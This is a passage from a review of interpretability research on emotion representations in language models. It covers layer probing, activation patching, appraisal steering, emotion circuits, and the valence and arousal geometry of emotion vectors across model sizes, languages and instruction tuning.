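Maheswaran and Desarkar may have found later layers because they used a stricter criterion, consistency across datasets. A probe tested on texts like its training data can score well by relying on quirks of that collection, such as its most common topics, and requiring consistency rules out much of that. But Tigges and colleagues also tested transfer to a new kind of text and found the middle layers best, so the criterion can't fully explain the difference. The model also matters. Choi and Weber applied one method to two models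 and found peaks about half and five-sixths of the way through. The peak in Gemma means little, since its probes did nearly as well at other layers.

### A sweep through 46 layers

A probe's accuracy can stay level while the arrangement of the emotions changes. Hollowell tracked this arrangement through all 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B, numbered 0 to 45. At each layer, Hollowell computed the similarity of every pair of the 171 emotion vectors and compared the pattern with the one at layer 31, chosen in advance because it is about two-thirds of the way through the network. The table's third column shows how many of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours are also among its ten nearest at layer 31. The last two columns show how the leading principal components correlate with human ratings.

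| Layers | Similarity to layer 31 | Neighbours shared, of 10 | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 0.887 | 6.93 | 0.465 | 0.229 |
| 12–21 | 0.898 | 7.09 | 0.476 | 0.245 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 8.82 | 0.685 | 0.272 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 9.76 | 0.735 | 0.646 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 9.55 | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 8.47 | 0.648 | 0.646 |

The arrangement of emotion concepts changes little in the first 22 layers, where it resembles layer 31's about as closely as the static embeddings' arrangement does. It consolidates between layers 22 and 26 and is nearly the same across layers 27 to 40. Valence strengthens during the consolidation, and arousal only after it. The arousal figures before layer 27 omit the sign of the correlation, which flips from layer to layer, so they overstate how stable the arousal axis is.

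Hollowell then looked for the layer at which an emotion vector starts to favour its own word. A technique called the logit lens applies the model's calculation for scoring possible next tokens to a vector from any layer. Among the 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, the median emotion word ranked about 23,700th for its own vector at layer 22 and about 5,400th at layer 23. Word frequency explained at most about 7 per cent of the variation in the layer at which a word became readable.

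The logit lens uses a calculation designed for the last layer, so it works poorly on early layers whatever they contain. A late start would therefore be unsurprising by itself. The jump's position is more informative because it comes just after the sharpest change in the arrangement, between layers 21 and 22, which Hollowell measured without the lens. Both results are averages over stories in one model, and they do not show that Gemma uses these layers to work out an emotion.

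Information can be easy to decode yet have little effect on a model's answers. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, used eight emotion directions in two small Qwen models to predict whether tweets were positive or negative, with 88.66 and 90.70 per cent accuracy. But removing those directions reduced the models' own accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than random changes of the same size did.

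### How a model works out somebody's emotion

A transformer layer has two parts. Attention uses several units called heads to copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and each head can draw on different tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, using thousands of simpler units called neurons. Both parts add their results to the residual stream.

Tak and colleagues located emotion inference within this structure in ten models from five families. They used 6,800 texts in which people described an event. Each writer also named the emotion the event caused and rated the event on scales such as how pleasant it was and how far someone else was responsible. One writer labelled "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" as pride. The researchers prompted each model to give an emotion label as its next token, and restricted the choice to the 13 labels in the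 data. The models matched the writer's label at least about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for human readers and about 7 per cent for guessing. The researchers analysed only the examples that a model got right.

After probing the layers, the researchers tried patching. They copied the last token's activation from one text into the run for a text with a different emotion, then checked whether the label changed to the first text's emotion. In Llama 3.2 1B, copying the residual stream had no effect in early layers and worked well from about layer 10. It was bound to work in late layers, because the residual stream already contains the finished answer by then. Copying only the attention output was more informative, because it worked only around layers 9 to 11. Copying the feed-forward output worked in slightly later layers.

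They also set parts of the network to zero or replaced them with noise. Attention at layer 10 mattered most, and after a certain depth they could remove all attention without changing the label. They also recorded which tokens the attention heads drew on most. Early layers concentrated on syntax, and layer 9 was the first to draw on the emotionally important words. These results suggest that attention in a few middle layers collects evidence about the emotion at the last token, the feed-forward parts then process it, and later layers mostly pass the result on.

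This account is convincing for the task Tak and colleagues set because different methods gave similar results. Their main patching experiments replaced activations across a wide window, five of the model's 16 layers at once, but knocking out single layers also pointed to layer 10. These experiments located where a model assembles an emotion label when prompted for one. A model continuing a story, with no request for a label, might use emotion information at other tokens and depths.

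### Changing the appraisal to change the emotion

Appraisal theories predict that changing how a person judges an event should change the person's emotion. Tak and colleagues tested whether the same holds when a model infers an emotion. At each layer, they fitted a linear probe to the writers' ratings of each appraisal, such as pleasantness or other-agency (how far another person caused the event). Each probe's weights form a direction that the researchers could add to the model's activations.

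Appraisal directions overlap, so adding one can also change the reading for another. For example, events people blame on others tend to be unpleasant. Suppose that in two dimensions the pleasantness direction is (1, 0) and the other-agency direction is (−0.6, 0.8). Adding the other-agency direction would also lower the reading for pleasantness. Subtracting the part that lies along pleasantness, (−0.6, 0), leaves (0, 0.8), and adding this remainder raises the reading for other-agency without changing the one for pleasantness. With more appraisals, the researchers removed the part of a direction that a combination of the others could reproduce, rescaled the remainder to length 1, and added it multiplied by a chosen strength.

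Adjusting the appraisals represented at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B changed its emotion labels much as appraisal theory predicts. Increasing other-agency produced more anger, and decreasing it produced more guilt. Increasing pleasantness produced joy and pride, while decreasing it produced sadness, guilt and anger. The same adjustments in earlier layers changed the labels in ways that made no psychological sense, and in later layers they had no effect.

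Tak and colleagues' main text reports that raising pleasantness and other-agency together produced more pride and no joy, but the caption for the same results reports more joy. Joy would fit the theory better, because people in their data feel pride about things they did themselves. Tak and colleagues also caution that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions inside the model. The interventions show that moving an activation along these directions changes the label, but not that the model normally computes pleasantness and blame first and derives the emotion from them.

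### Removing knowledge about emotions

In *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference* (2023, later published in *iScience*), Li, Su and colleagues started from what people know about emotions and looked for units that reflect that knowledge. Kristen Lindquist, a co-author, has studied patients with semantic dementia who had lost such knowledge. The experiment resembles a controlled version of that damage in a system that learned only from text.

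The model was RoBERTa, which learned by filling in words missing from sentences. For each of 27 emotions, the researchers kept the model fixed and trained a prompt of 100 artificial tokens to get RoBERTa to answer yes or no to whether a Reddit comment expressed that emotion. Accuracy ranged from 68.04 per cent for realization to 96.43 per cent for gratitude, and was higher for emotions on which human raters agreed more.

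They then ran each prompt without comment and recorded the values of 36,864 units. Separately, people rated the 27 emotions on 14 attributes: valence, arousal, resemblance to six facial expressions, and six appraisals. A unit counted as related to valence, for example, if its values were similar for emotions that people rated as similar in valence and different for the others. The units related to each attribute were spread across all the layers.

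Next, Li and colleagues zeroed the units most related to one attribute and repeated the 27 tasks. For 12 of the 14 attributes, accuracy fell further than when they zeroed the same number of random units. The exceptions were resemblance to a disgusted face and an appraisal called self-relativity. The difference was greatest with 4,000 units, about 11 per cent of the total. The attributes that mattered more to RoBERTa's accuracy also tended to matter more when people judged how similar emotions are, with an average correlation of 0.473.

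Li and colleagues conclude that knowledge from language is sufficient, in principle, to tell emotions apart. Their experiment supports this for recognising emotions in comments, including the role of knowledge about how faces look. However, the researchers trained the prompts on labelled comments, so the prompts may add information of their own, which complicates the conclusion somewhat.

Despite the apparent contradiction, the spread across all layers could be compatible with Tak and colleagues' finding that emotion information is concentrated in the middle layers. A model could store facts about anger throughout the network and still combine evidence about a particular text in a few layers. The two architectures also differ: RoBERTa uses the words on both sides of a gap, while the models that Tak and colleagues studied process text from left to right.

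### How a model expresses an emotion

Recognising an emotion in text is a different task from expressing it. A good customer-service assistant, for example, recognises anger in a complaint without writing an angry reply. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs "Feel"?* that earlier studies had examined only recognition, and they set out to find what produces emotional expression.

Their design separates the emotion of the reply from that of the input. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 480 short descriptions of everyday events with good, neutral or bad outcomes and no explicit emotion words. Llama-3.2-3B then had to respond to every event in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust, so it might have to react angrily to a successful product launch. In the activations at the last token, clusters for the six emotions began to appear at layer 9 of 28. Relative to the model's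 depth, this is earlier than where Tak and colleagues located emotion inference, possibly because the instruction names the emotion and the model doesn't have to infer it. The researchers then built emotion vectors by subtracting each event's average activation over its six versions, which removes most of what the event contributes. After this subtraction, the emotions formed distinct clusters even in the first layer.

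To find the neurons that contribute to an emotion, Wang and colleagues calculated how far each one pushes the residual stream in that emotion's direction. A neuron multiplies its fixed output weights by its current activation and adds the result to the stream. With the fear vector (−1, 1) from the earlier toy example, a neuron with output weights (−0.3, 0.4) and an activation of 2 contributes 2 × (0.3 + 0.4) / √2 = 0.99. They tested attention heads by setting one at a time to zero and measuring how much the emotion's score fell.

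In Llama, removing two to four of the top neurons in each layer lowered the score sharply, and removing more made little further difference. This test is partly circular, because the neurons were chosen for how much they add to the score. Stronger evidence comes from boosting the top neurons or heads, which raised the score when the prompt contained no instruction about emotion.

Wang and colleagues then assembled a circuit for each emotion. They shifted the output of each attention and feed-forward part along the emotion's direction and measured how far the final activation moved. They gave parts with more influence a larger share of a fixed total of neurons and heads, averaging ten per part. The circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (overlap 0.056) but many more heads (0.454). To test the circuits, the researchers amplified each one without asking for an emotion and used GPT-4o-mini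 to judge the tone of the replies, with some manual checking. The table gives average success over the six emotions on new events.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the emotion | 98.96% | 91.7% |
| Steering with an emotion vector | 91.22% | 32.5% |
| Amplifying the circuit | 99.65% | 66.18% |

Wang and colleagues' main result, 99.65 per cent, applies only to Llama. In Qwen, the circuits did better than steering but much worse than a plain request, even at twice the strength, and success ranged from 18 per cent for anger to 100 per cent for disgust. The researchers suggest that Qwen's safety training makes it resist steering towards negative emotions. If so, the resistance doesn't extend to plain requests, because Qwen replied angrily 96 per cent of the time when asked to.

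The evidence for a few specialised components is also weaker in Qwen. Removing the top two neurons per layer lowered the anger score by 100, but removing 512 lowered it by 837, so no small group of neurons accounts for most of the effect. Removing one random attention head per layer lowered the score by 129, more than removing the top-ranked head did for five of the six emotions. Removing random neurons had almost no effect, so the evidence for specialised neurons is much stronger than the evidence for specialised heads.

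Recognising and expressing emotion probably share some machinery. Tigges and colleagues found their sentiment direction in a model's activations as it read text, and steering the model toward the negative end of that direction made its continuation of a glowing review increasingly hostile. Choi and Weber likewise changed the emotional tone of generated text with directions from probes trained on recognition. These results concern broad directions, and it is unknown how far the individual components overlap. Tak and colleagues did their detailed work on Llama's 1B model and Wang and colleagues on the 3B one, so their findings can't be matched component by component. A direct test would remove the neurons behind angry replies and check whether the same model can still recognise anger in what people write.

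## The shape of the emotion space

A probe that distinguishes anger from joy does not show whether a model represents anger as closer to fear or to disgust. To map these relationships, researchers need vectors for many emotions, built from texts that differ as little as possible except in emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues published a method for building them in April 2026, and later studies use it as their reference point.

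### How Anthropic made the vectors

The method starts with 171 emotion words and 100 story topics. Many of the words are near-synonyms, such as "afraid", "frightened", "scared" and "terrified", and a few, such as "sleepy", "stubborn" and "docile", name states that many people would not call emotions. Most of the topics could suit almost any emotion, for example a neighbour wanting to install a fence, an employee having to train their replacement, or someone finding an unsigned birthday card in the mailbox. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories for each pairing of topic and emotion, 205,200 in all. Because every emotion has the same topics, the difference between "proud" and "guilty" can't come from one having more stories about weddings.

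The researchers told Claude to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances, and never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym. If the stories had named the emotion, the vectors might have detected little more than the word itself. But the stories could still use stock phrases. In three of the ten published samples for "desperate" and "nervous" (five for each), somebody wipes their hands on their jeans.

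The researchers computed each emotion's vector by averaging the activations over that emotion's 1,200 stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracting the overall mean. To remove patterns unrelated to emotion, they used neutral dialogues written by Claude. In these, a person asks an AI assistant about programming, history or a practical task, and neither expresses any feeling or uses pleasantries such as "Great question!".

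Anthropic's 171 vectors are differences between average activations, for emotions that the researchers chose in advance, so they can't show that Claude itself divides emotion into 171 kinds. Many press accounts wrongly say that Anthropic found the vectors with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers then look for features with a recognisable meaning. Early in the project, one team member did explore emotion features from dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

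### Ten families and two axes

In Claude, the vectors for fear and anxiety point in similar directions, as do those for sadness and grief, while joy and sadness have a negative cosine similarity. Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the vectors into ten families with k-means, which groups vectors so that each is closest to its own group's average. One family contains joy, excitement and elation, another sadness, grief and melancholy, and a third anger, hostility and frustration. The researcher sets the number of families in k-means, so the result isn't evidence that emotions fall into exactly ten.

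The first principal component runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and accounts for 26 per cent of the variance among the vectors. The second accounts for 15 per cent and separates serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones. (Hollowell points out that axis labels in the same paper give 27 and 14 per cent.) For the 45 words that Russell and Mehrabian's raters also judged, the first component correlates with human valence at 0.81 and the second with human arousal at 0.66, so they account for 66 and 44 per cent of the variation in those ratings, respectively. Together, the two components account for only 41 per cent of the variance among the vectors, so most of what distinguishes one emotion from another in Claude lies outside the plane that resembles Russell's circle.

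Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this structure particularly surprising. They treat it as a sanity check, and expect that a simple embeddings model might produce something similar from the same stories, or even from the emotion words alone. The earlier results on word vectors and Gemma's embeddings support this expectation for valence but not for arousal. *Using Single-Trial Representational Similarity Analysis with EEG to track semantic similarity* (2021) reports the same pattern in vectors made with a method called word2vec. One leading dimension matched human valence ratings almost perfectly, but the researchers were surprised to find no trace of arousal.

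### The same map in an open model

In Hollowell's replication in Gemma 2 27B, the first two components account for 26.7 and 13.4 per cent of the variance, close to the shares in Claude. The first correlates with human ratings of valence (0.72) but barely with arousal (−0.13), and the second correlates with arousal (0.67) but barely with valence (−0.02). With 45 rated words, the 95 per cent interval for the valence correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85, so the gap between Gemma's 0.72 and Claude's 0.81 could easily be due to chance.

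Gemma 2 27B is a base model and not one of Anthropic's, so this arrangement doesn't depend on assistant training or on anything peculiar to Claude's network. It may still depend on Claude's writing, because both studies used Claude's fiction. Hollowell therefore measured, on 723 documents from outside the stories, whether the readings of each pair of emotion vectors rise and fall together from token to token. The pattern closely matched the vectors' cosine similarities (0.907). Some of this agreement is to be expected whatever the text, because two nearly parallel vectors give nearly the same reading on any activation.

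The families are less stable than the axes. K-means starts from random positions and can settle on different groupings, so Hollowell ran it 50 times and measured agreement between runs with the adjusted Rand index. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Pairs of runs on Gemma scored 0.686 on average and 0.467 at worst. Gemma's groupings scored 0.66 on average against the families published for Claude, about the same as against each other. The two models may therefore group emotions similarly, even though the published lists differ.

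Emotions vary in how clearly they belong to one family. In the anger family, 95 per cent of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours are from the same family, compared with 58 per cent among warm emotions such as compassion. A family of fatigue words scores only 28 per cent, but its maximum is 30 per cent because it has only four members. "Infatuated" is the least clear case. Its one fairly close neighbour is "aroused", with a similarity of 0.548, and its other ties are weak and spread over several families.

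### Why arousal comes and goes

Despite the 0.67, Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because only valence held up across layers and for smaller sets of emotions as well as the full 171. Other groups have found arousal even harder to isolate.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made vectors for 27 emotions from Reddit comments, using the activation at the last token. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used the same 171 words as before but had two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, write the stories. Each model then read both sets of stories. Paired figures in the table list Apertus first, then Gemma.

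| Study | Emotions | Texts | Valence, first component | Arousal, second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | 171 | Claude's stories, 1,200 per emotion | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | 171 | Claude's stories, 1,200 per emotion | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | 171 | Gemma's stories, 9 per emotion | 0.76 and 0.83 | 0.45 and 0.41 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | 171 | Apertus's stories, 9 per emotion | 0.72 and 0.79 | 0.17 and 0.21 |
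| Sun and colleagues | 27 | Reddit comments | 0.89 | 0.54 (best of any component) |

The first two rows come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The other rows show the best result from any layer, which makes the low figures for arousal more striking.

When Sun and colleagues fitted a weighted combination of several components in Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation with arousal ratings rose from 0.54 to 0.87, so they did not conclude that their models lack information about arousal. On the two fitted axes, the emotions lie roughly on a circle, as in Russell's model. This supports the circumplex less strongly than an unsupervised map would, because the researchers fitted the axes to ratings of the same emotions. The model itself had rated how pleasant and how activated each emotion is, although human ratings gave an even better fit (0.95).

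A combination of several components can also fit 27 points closely by chance, so the axes need to be tested on other data. Sun and colleagues used them to predict human ratings of 44,728 single words, with correlations of 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. They attribute the gap to the lack of context.

The number of emotions can produce this kind of result when two principal components account for similar shares of the variance. The emotions then spread almost equally in every direction within the plane of those two components, so adding or dropping a few emotion words can rotate the axes. In Gemma 2 27B, the second component accounts for 13.4 per cent of the variance and the third for 11.6.

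Hollowell found that the best combination of the two components has a correlation of 0.75 with human arousal. If we assume for simplicity that the spread is equal in all directions, a component at an angle θ to the best direction has a correlation of 0.75 × cos θ with arousal, which is 0.72 at 15°, 0.53 at 45° and 0.19 at 75°. When both components are at 45°, neither looks much like an arousal axis, even though their best combination still has a correlation of 0.75.

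To test the effect of the number of emotions directly, Hollowell drew random sets of 27 from the 171 and recomputed the components for each set. In two-thirds of the draws, arousal no longer matched the second component. Its median correlation with that component was 0.43, and the middle half of the draws ranged from 0.19 to 0.65. Neither the correction for neutral text nor the choice of human ratings explained the result. Skipping the correction left the correlation at 0.62 for the full set, and switching to the ratings that Sun and colleagues used gave 0.64.

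Using few emotions is therefore enough to hide the arousal axis, but the choice of emotions may matter too. Random draws keep roughly the same mix of words as the full list, whereas the Reddit labels may have a different mix. Sun and colleagues give relief and sadness as examples of low arousal, while the list of 171 includes "serene", "relaxed", "sluggish" and "droopy". Arousal varies less in a list with few low-arousal emotions, so it is less likely to form a separate component. Nobody has yet separated this effect from the effect of using fewer emotions.

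Even smaller sets of emotions show the same imbalance between valence and arousal. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) used six emotions and compared 21 combinations of model and material. The first component had a correlation above 0.8 with at least one set of human valence ratings in 14 combinations, but reached that level for arousal in only four. With six points, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

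Van der Ben and colleagues used all 171 emotions, so the number of emotions can't explain their results. The difference came from which model wrote the stories. Both models' correlations with arousal were at least twice as high when they read Gemma's stories as when they read Apertus's, so the advantage does not come from a model reading its own prose. The researchers suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in bodily signs of arousal, but they did not test this.

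The suggestion is plausible, given how close the second and third components can be. An emotion vector is an average over stories, so if a writer makes serene characters a little too lively and ecstatic ones a little too restrained, the vectors differ less in arousal. Because variance depends on the square of such differences, shrinking every emotion's position on the second component by 7 per cent in Gemma 2 27B would be enough to put that component behind the third. The small number of stories probably matters as well. With nine stories per emotion instead of 1,200, random variation in each average is about √(1,200 / 9), or 11.5, times as large, which may be why even Gemma's stories give a figure below Anthropic's 0.66.

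Some of the variation comes from differences between the models. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) gave six Gemma 2 models the same set of stories for the 171 emotions. The correlation with valence stayed between 0.71 and 0.78, but the correlation with arousal ranged from 0.36 to 0.67.

Even valence can lose its component while the arrangement of the emotions changes little. In Gemma-4-E4B, using Apertus's stories, van der Ben and colleagues found that the first component's correlation with valence fell from a peak of 0.79 to near zero by layer 18 of 42. Yet the similarity between the arrangements at any two layers was at least 0.73, where 1 means identical. As with the word vectors, information can be present without having its own axis. The studies disagree about whether arousal stands out enough to get its own axis,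 which depends on the emotions, the stories and the model.

### Bends and extra dimensions

Russell's circle allows for emotions that are calm and very pleasant, or calm and very unpleasant. Some psychologists prefer a V, with neutral states at the bottom and arousal rising towards both ends, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense. In a perfect V, valence determines arousal but has no linear correlation with it. For example, if three emotions have valences of −1, 0 and 1 and arousals of 1, 0 and 1, the correlation is zero.

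Choi and Weber found a V of this kind in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B. They measured the distance between two emotions by how accurately their classifier for that pair could tell them apart, then drew a two-dimensional map that preserves these distances as well as possible. After rotation and rescaling, the map matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance at 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of Llama's 80.

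They then used Isomap to test whether the space itself is curved. Isomap measures the distance between two emotions along a path through neighbouring emotions. If the space bends sharply, a map based on these distances should keep neighbours together better than one based on straight-line distances. It did so only when the map had a single dimension, where Isomap can unroll the V into a line. With two or more dimensions, the two kinds of map were about equally good, and Choi and Weber call the space "almost Euclidean". That is reassuring for anyone who studies emotions with straight directions and weighted sums. The V is also faint in Hollowell's vectors, where distance from neutral valence correlates at only 0.24 with the second component.

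Choi and Weber also estimate the number of dimensions using the participation ratio, (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …), where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the axes. The ratio equals 2 when two axes share the variance equally and the others have none. They report about 17 for Gemma and between 9 and 14 for Mistral, far more than two. The distance measure probably inflates the figure for Gemma. Gemma's classifiers were so accurate that most pairs of emotions are almost equally far apart, and 20 points at exactly equal distances need 19 dimensions. But Anthropic's vectors, which don't depend on classifiers, also have most of their variance outside the first two components.

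### Across languages

All the maps so far come from English text. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) asked whether models place emotions similarly when people write in other languages and styles. They used neutral sentences that an earlier project had rewritten to express different emotions to find the directions in which emotion varies in Llama, OLMo and Ministral models. They then compared these directions with the models' activations on human writing, including English tweets and headlines, Spanish tweets, Italian YouTube comments, Hindi short stories, French texts for children and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

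For each emotion, the average activation on the human texts had a cosine similarity of between 0.83 and 0.94 with the average on the rewritten sentences, and the similarity was about as high for the other languages as for English. This alone could reflect what all the texts share, since even opposite emotions can have similar averages until the shared part is removed. Classifiers that used only the directions from the rewritten sentences give firmer evidence. They identified the emotion in human texts 39 to 47 per cent of the time, which was above chance but far from reliable, and did about as well in other languages as in English.

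Finer relationships between emotions carry over less well. Reichman and colleagues also measured how much the distances between emotions stretch or shrink from one kind of text to another. In the instruction-tuned version of OLMo, these distances were severely distorted in about half the layers, even though the emotions kept roughly the same directions. A model can therefore have the same valence axis for two languages but place envy and anger, for example, farther apart in one than in the other.

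Their reading of the axes adds to the doubts about arousal. They interpret the first component as valence, the second as dominance, the third as the contrast between approaching and avoiding something, and only the fourth, tentatively, as arousal. But they named the axes from the order of the emotions along them, without comparing the axes with human ratings. They also had only nine categories, including neutral, so one or two emotions can decide what an axis seems to mean.

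Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, used sparse autoencoders on Gemma and Llama models. For each of 26 emotions, they chose up to ten closely related words in English and up to ten in Chinese, using databases of human word associations. They collected every autoencoder feature that these words activated. This is a loose definition of an emotion feature. In one configuration, the English words activated 8,249 features, about half the dictionary, so many of them must have other uses too.

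Wu and colleagues also drew a three-dimensional map of thousands of words, in which related emotions cluster together and valence and arousal change gradually across the space. The mapping method was given the emotion labels, so the clusters partly result from the method. Their test against human ratings is more informative. They trained a program to predict people's valence and arousal ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words from the features, and tested it on words left out of the training. Features in both the English and Chinese emotion sets predicted the ratings as well as the whole dictionary did, and much better than features in neither set. As elsewhere, valence was easier to predict than arousal.

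A program trained on English words could also predict ratings of Chinese words, and vice versa, though less accurately than within one language. Some of the features must therefore respond to valence and arousal in both languages. The loss of accuracy could come from differences in how English and Chinese speakers rate words, in how the models represent the two languages, or both.

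## How size and later training change emotion representations

Maps of emotion in Claude, Gemma and Llama describe finished models. They don't show when the arrangement forms during training, whether larger models arrange emotions differently, or how much the arrangement changes when developers turn a base model into an assistant.

### Emotion trees in larger and smaller models

Some psychologists arrange emotions in a tree instead of a circle, with a few broad emotions such as joy at the top and narrower ones such as optimism beneath them. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues looked for such a tree in models' outputs in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 5,000 descriptions of emotional situations and added "The emotion in this sentence is" to the end of each. They then recorded the probability a model assigned to each of 135 emotion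 words coming next. The words came from a 1987 study by the psychologist Phillip Shaver and colleagues, which grouped them under love, joy, surprise, anger, sadness and fear.

For every pair of words, the researchers multiplied the words' probabilities in each situation and added up the products. Suppose a model gives "joy" and "optimism" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 in one situation, and 0.9 and 0.1 in another. Their joint score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.29. "Optimism" scores 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.17 with itself, and "joy" scores 0.5² + 0.9² = 1.06. If these are the only two words, the joint score is 63 per cent of the total for "optimism" (0.29 / (0.29 + 0.17)) and 21 per cent of the total for "joy" (0.29 / (0.29 + 1.06)). When the larger share exceeds a chosen threshold, "optimism" becomes a child of "joy".

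GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) produced trees that became larger and deeper as model size increased. Words from the same Shaver group tended to share a parent in these trees. The researchers compare this growth with how children learn to distinguish more specific emotions.

The rule for choosing parents is crude. Both shares have the same numerator, so the parent is always the word with the larger total, which is roughly the word the model uses more. Broad terms tend to be common, but a word can be common for other reasons. The trees also come from outputs, so they might miss emotions that a small model distinguishes in its activations but rarely names.

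Okawa and colleagues then tested whether Llama 405B labels emotions differently when it answers as a particular kind of person, such as a woman or an Asian person. GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios for each of the 135 emotion words without using the word itself, and Llama was asked to name the emotion in each scenario. With no identity in the prompt, Llama chose the intended word 15.2 per cent of the time and a word from the right Shaver group 87.1 per cent of the time. Accuracy was lower for female, Black, low-income and less educated personas than for male, White, high-income and highly educated ones, and lowest for a low-income Black woman. Llama tended to label negative emotions as shame for Asian personas and as guilt for Hindu ones. For physically disabled personas, it mislabelled 26.5 per cent of all emotions as frustration.

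Some of these patterns also appear in people. When 60 online participants sorted one scenario per word into the six groups, Black participants tended to read fear as anger and women tended to read anger as fear. Llama's corresponding personas showed the same tendencies, but more weakly. Only two participants were Asian, too few to show whether people share the pattern for shame. An answer counted as correct if it matched the emotion that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write about, which people might reasonably dispute. This makes it hard to tell how much of the bias is stereotyping and how much is accurate imitation of how different groups use emotion words.

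### Size and the arrangement inside the model

Hollowell gave the same 205,200 stories to Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and compared their activations instead of their outputs. Each size has a base version and a version that Google tuned to follow instructions. The last column of the table is the participation ratio of the 171 emotion vectors.

| Gemma 2 model | Variance on first component | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal | Effective directions |
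|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31.6% | 0.711 | 0.499 | 6.9 |
| 2B tuned | 31.9% | 0.764 | 0.363 | 6.9 |
| 9B base | 29.8% | 0.715 | 0.577 | 7.3 |
| 9B tuned | 29.2% | 0.777 | 0.554 | 7.6 |
| 27B base | 26.7% | 0.720 | 0.668 | 8.4 |
| 27B tuned | 27.3% | 0.772 | 0.578 | 8.3 |

The arrangement of emotions changes little with model size. Hollowell compared the models' lists of similarities between emotions, and every comparison scored above 0.99. Part of this agreement comes from the stories. A related test involved matching emotions across different story topics. A baseline that used only the words in the stories chose the right emotion out of 171 about 88 per cent of the time, which was as accurate as using the models' vectors.

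Larger models put less of their variance on the valence component and spread it over more directions, which is the clearest trend in the table and the opposite of what Hollowell had predicted. The extra directions could allow finer distinctions, which would fit the deeper trees in larger Llama models. However, a simple classifier identified the emotion of new stories about equally well at every size. But Zhang and Zhong found that their probes separated emotions better in larger Qwen and Llama models, so the effect of size may depend on the model family or on the texts.

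The correlation for arousal also seems to rise with size in the base models, from 0.499 to 0.668, but this depends on a rounding decision. The point two-thirds of the way through the smallest model's 26 layers falls between layers 17 and 18. Hollowell used layer 17, but at layer 18 the correlation is 0.656.

Only the two 27B models have the jump halfway through the network, where the words for emotions start to rank high on their own vectors. In the 2B and 9B models, the typical emotion word ranks high from the first layer. Size may not be the cause, because Google trained the two smaller models by distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce a larger model's predictions, but trained the 27B model from scratch.

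Comparing models of different sizes is a poor substitute for following one model through training. The developers of some open models, including Pythia, publish checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during pretraining, but no published study seems to have used them to track how the arrangement of emotions develops. In Gemma 2 27B, valence appears in earlier layers than arousal, but without such a study, researchers don't know whether it also appears earlier in training. Researchers would need to check their method at every checkpoint, because emotion vectors can be hard to extract from small models and might be equally hard to extract from partly trained ones.

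### The same map, read differently

Pretraining is enough to produce the arrangement, since Hollowell found it in a base model. Instruction tuning changes it only slightly. At every size, tuning raises the correlation with valence by 0.05 or 0.06 and lowers the correlation with arousal by between 0.02 and 0.14. Hollowell had decided in advance to disregard changes smaller than 0.15, but that threshold turned out to be stricter than necessary, so these small shifts may be real.

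Hollowell aligned the valence and arousal axes of each base model with those of its tuned version, then ranked the 171 emotions by how far they had shifted. At all three model sizes, "regretful" was in the top five, "guilty" in the top six and "remorseful" in the top thirteen. A test of whether assistant training shifts moral emotions more than others found no detectable difference, but it included only seven moral emotions, too few to rule out a large difference.

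Post-training may change which emotion representations a model uses, even if the way they are arranged stays the same. Sofroniew and colleagues examined this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by applying the same emotion probes to the base model and the post-trained one. The two models' readings were less closely correlated on challenging prompts (0.67) than on neutral ones (0.83). Post-training raised the readings for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and lowered those for "exuberant" and "spiteful". Since "exuberant" is pleasant and "spiteful" is not, the shift looks more like a move towards low arousal than towards unpleasant emotions, and it doesn't show that the Assistant is sad.

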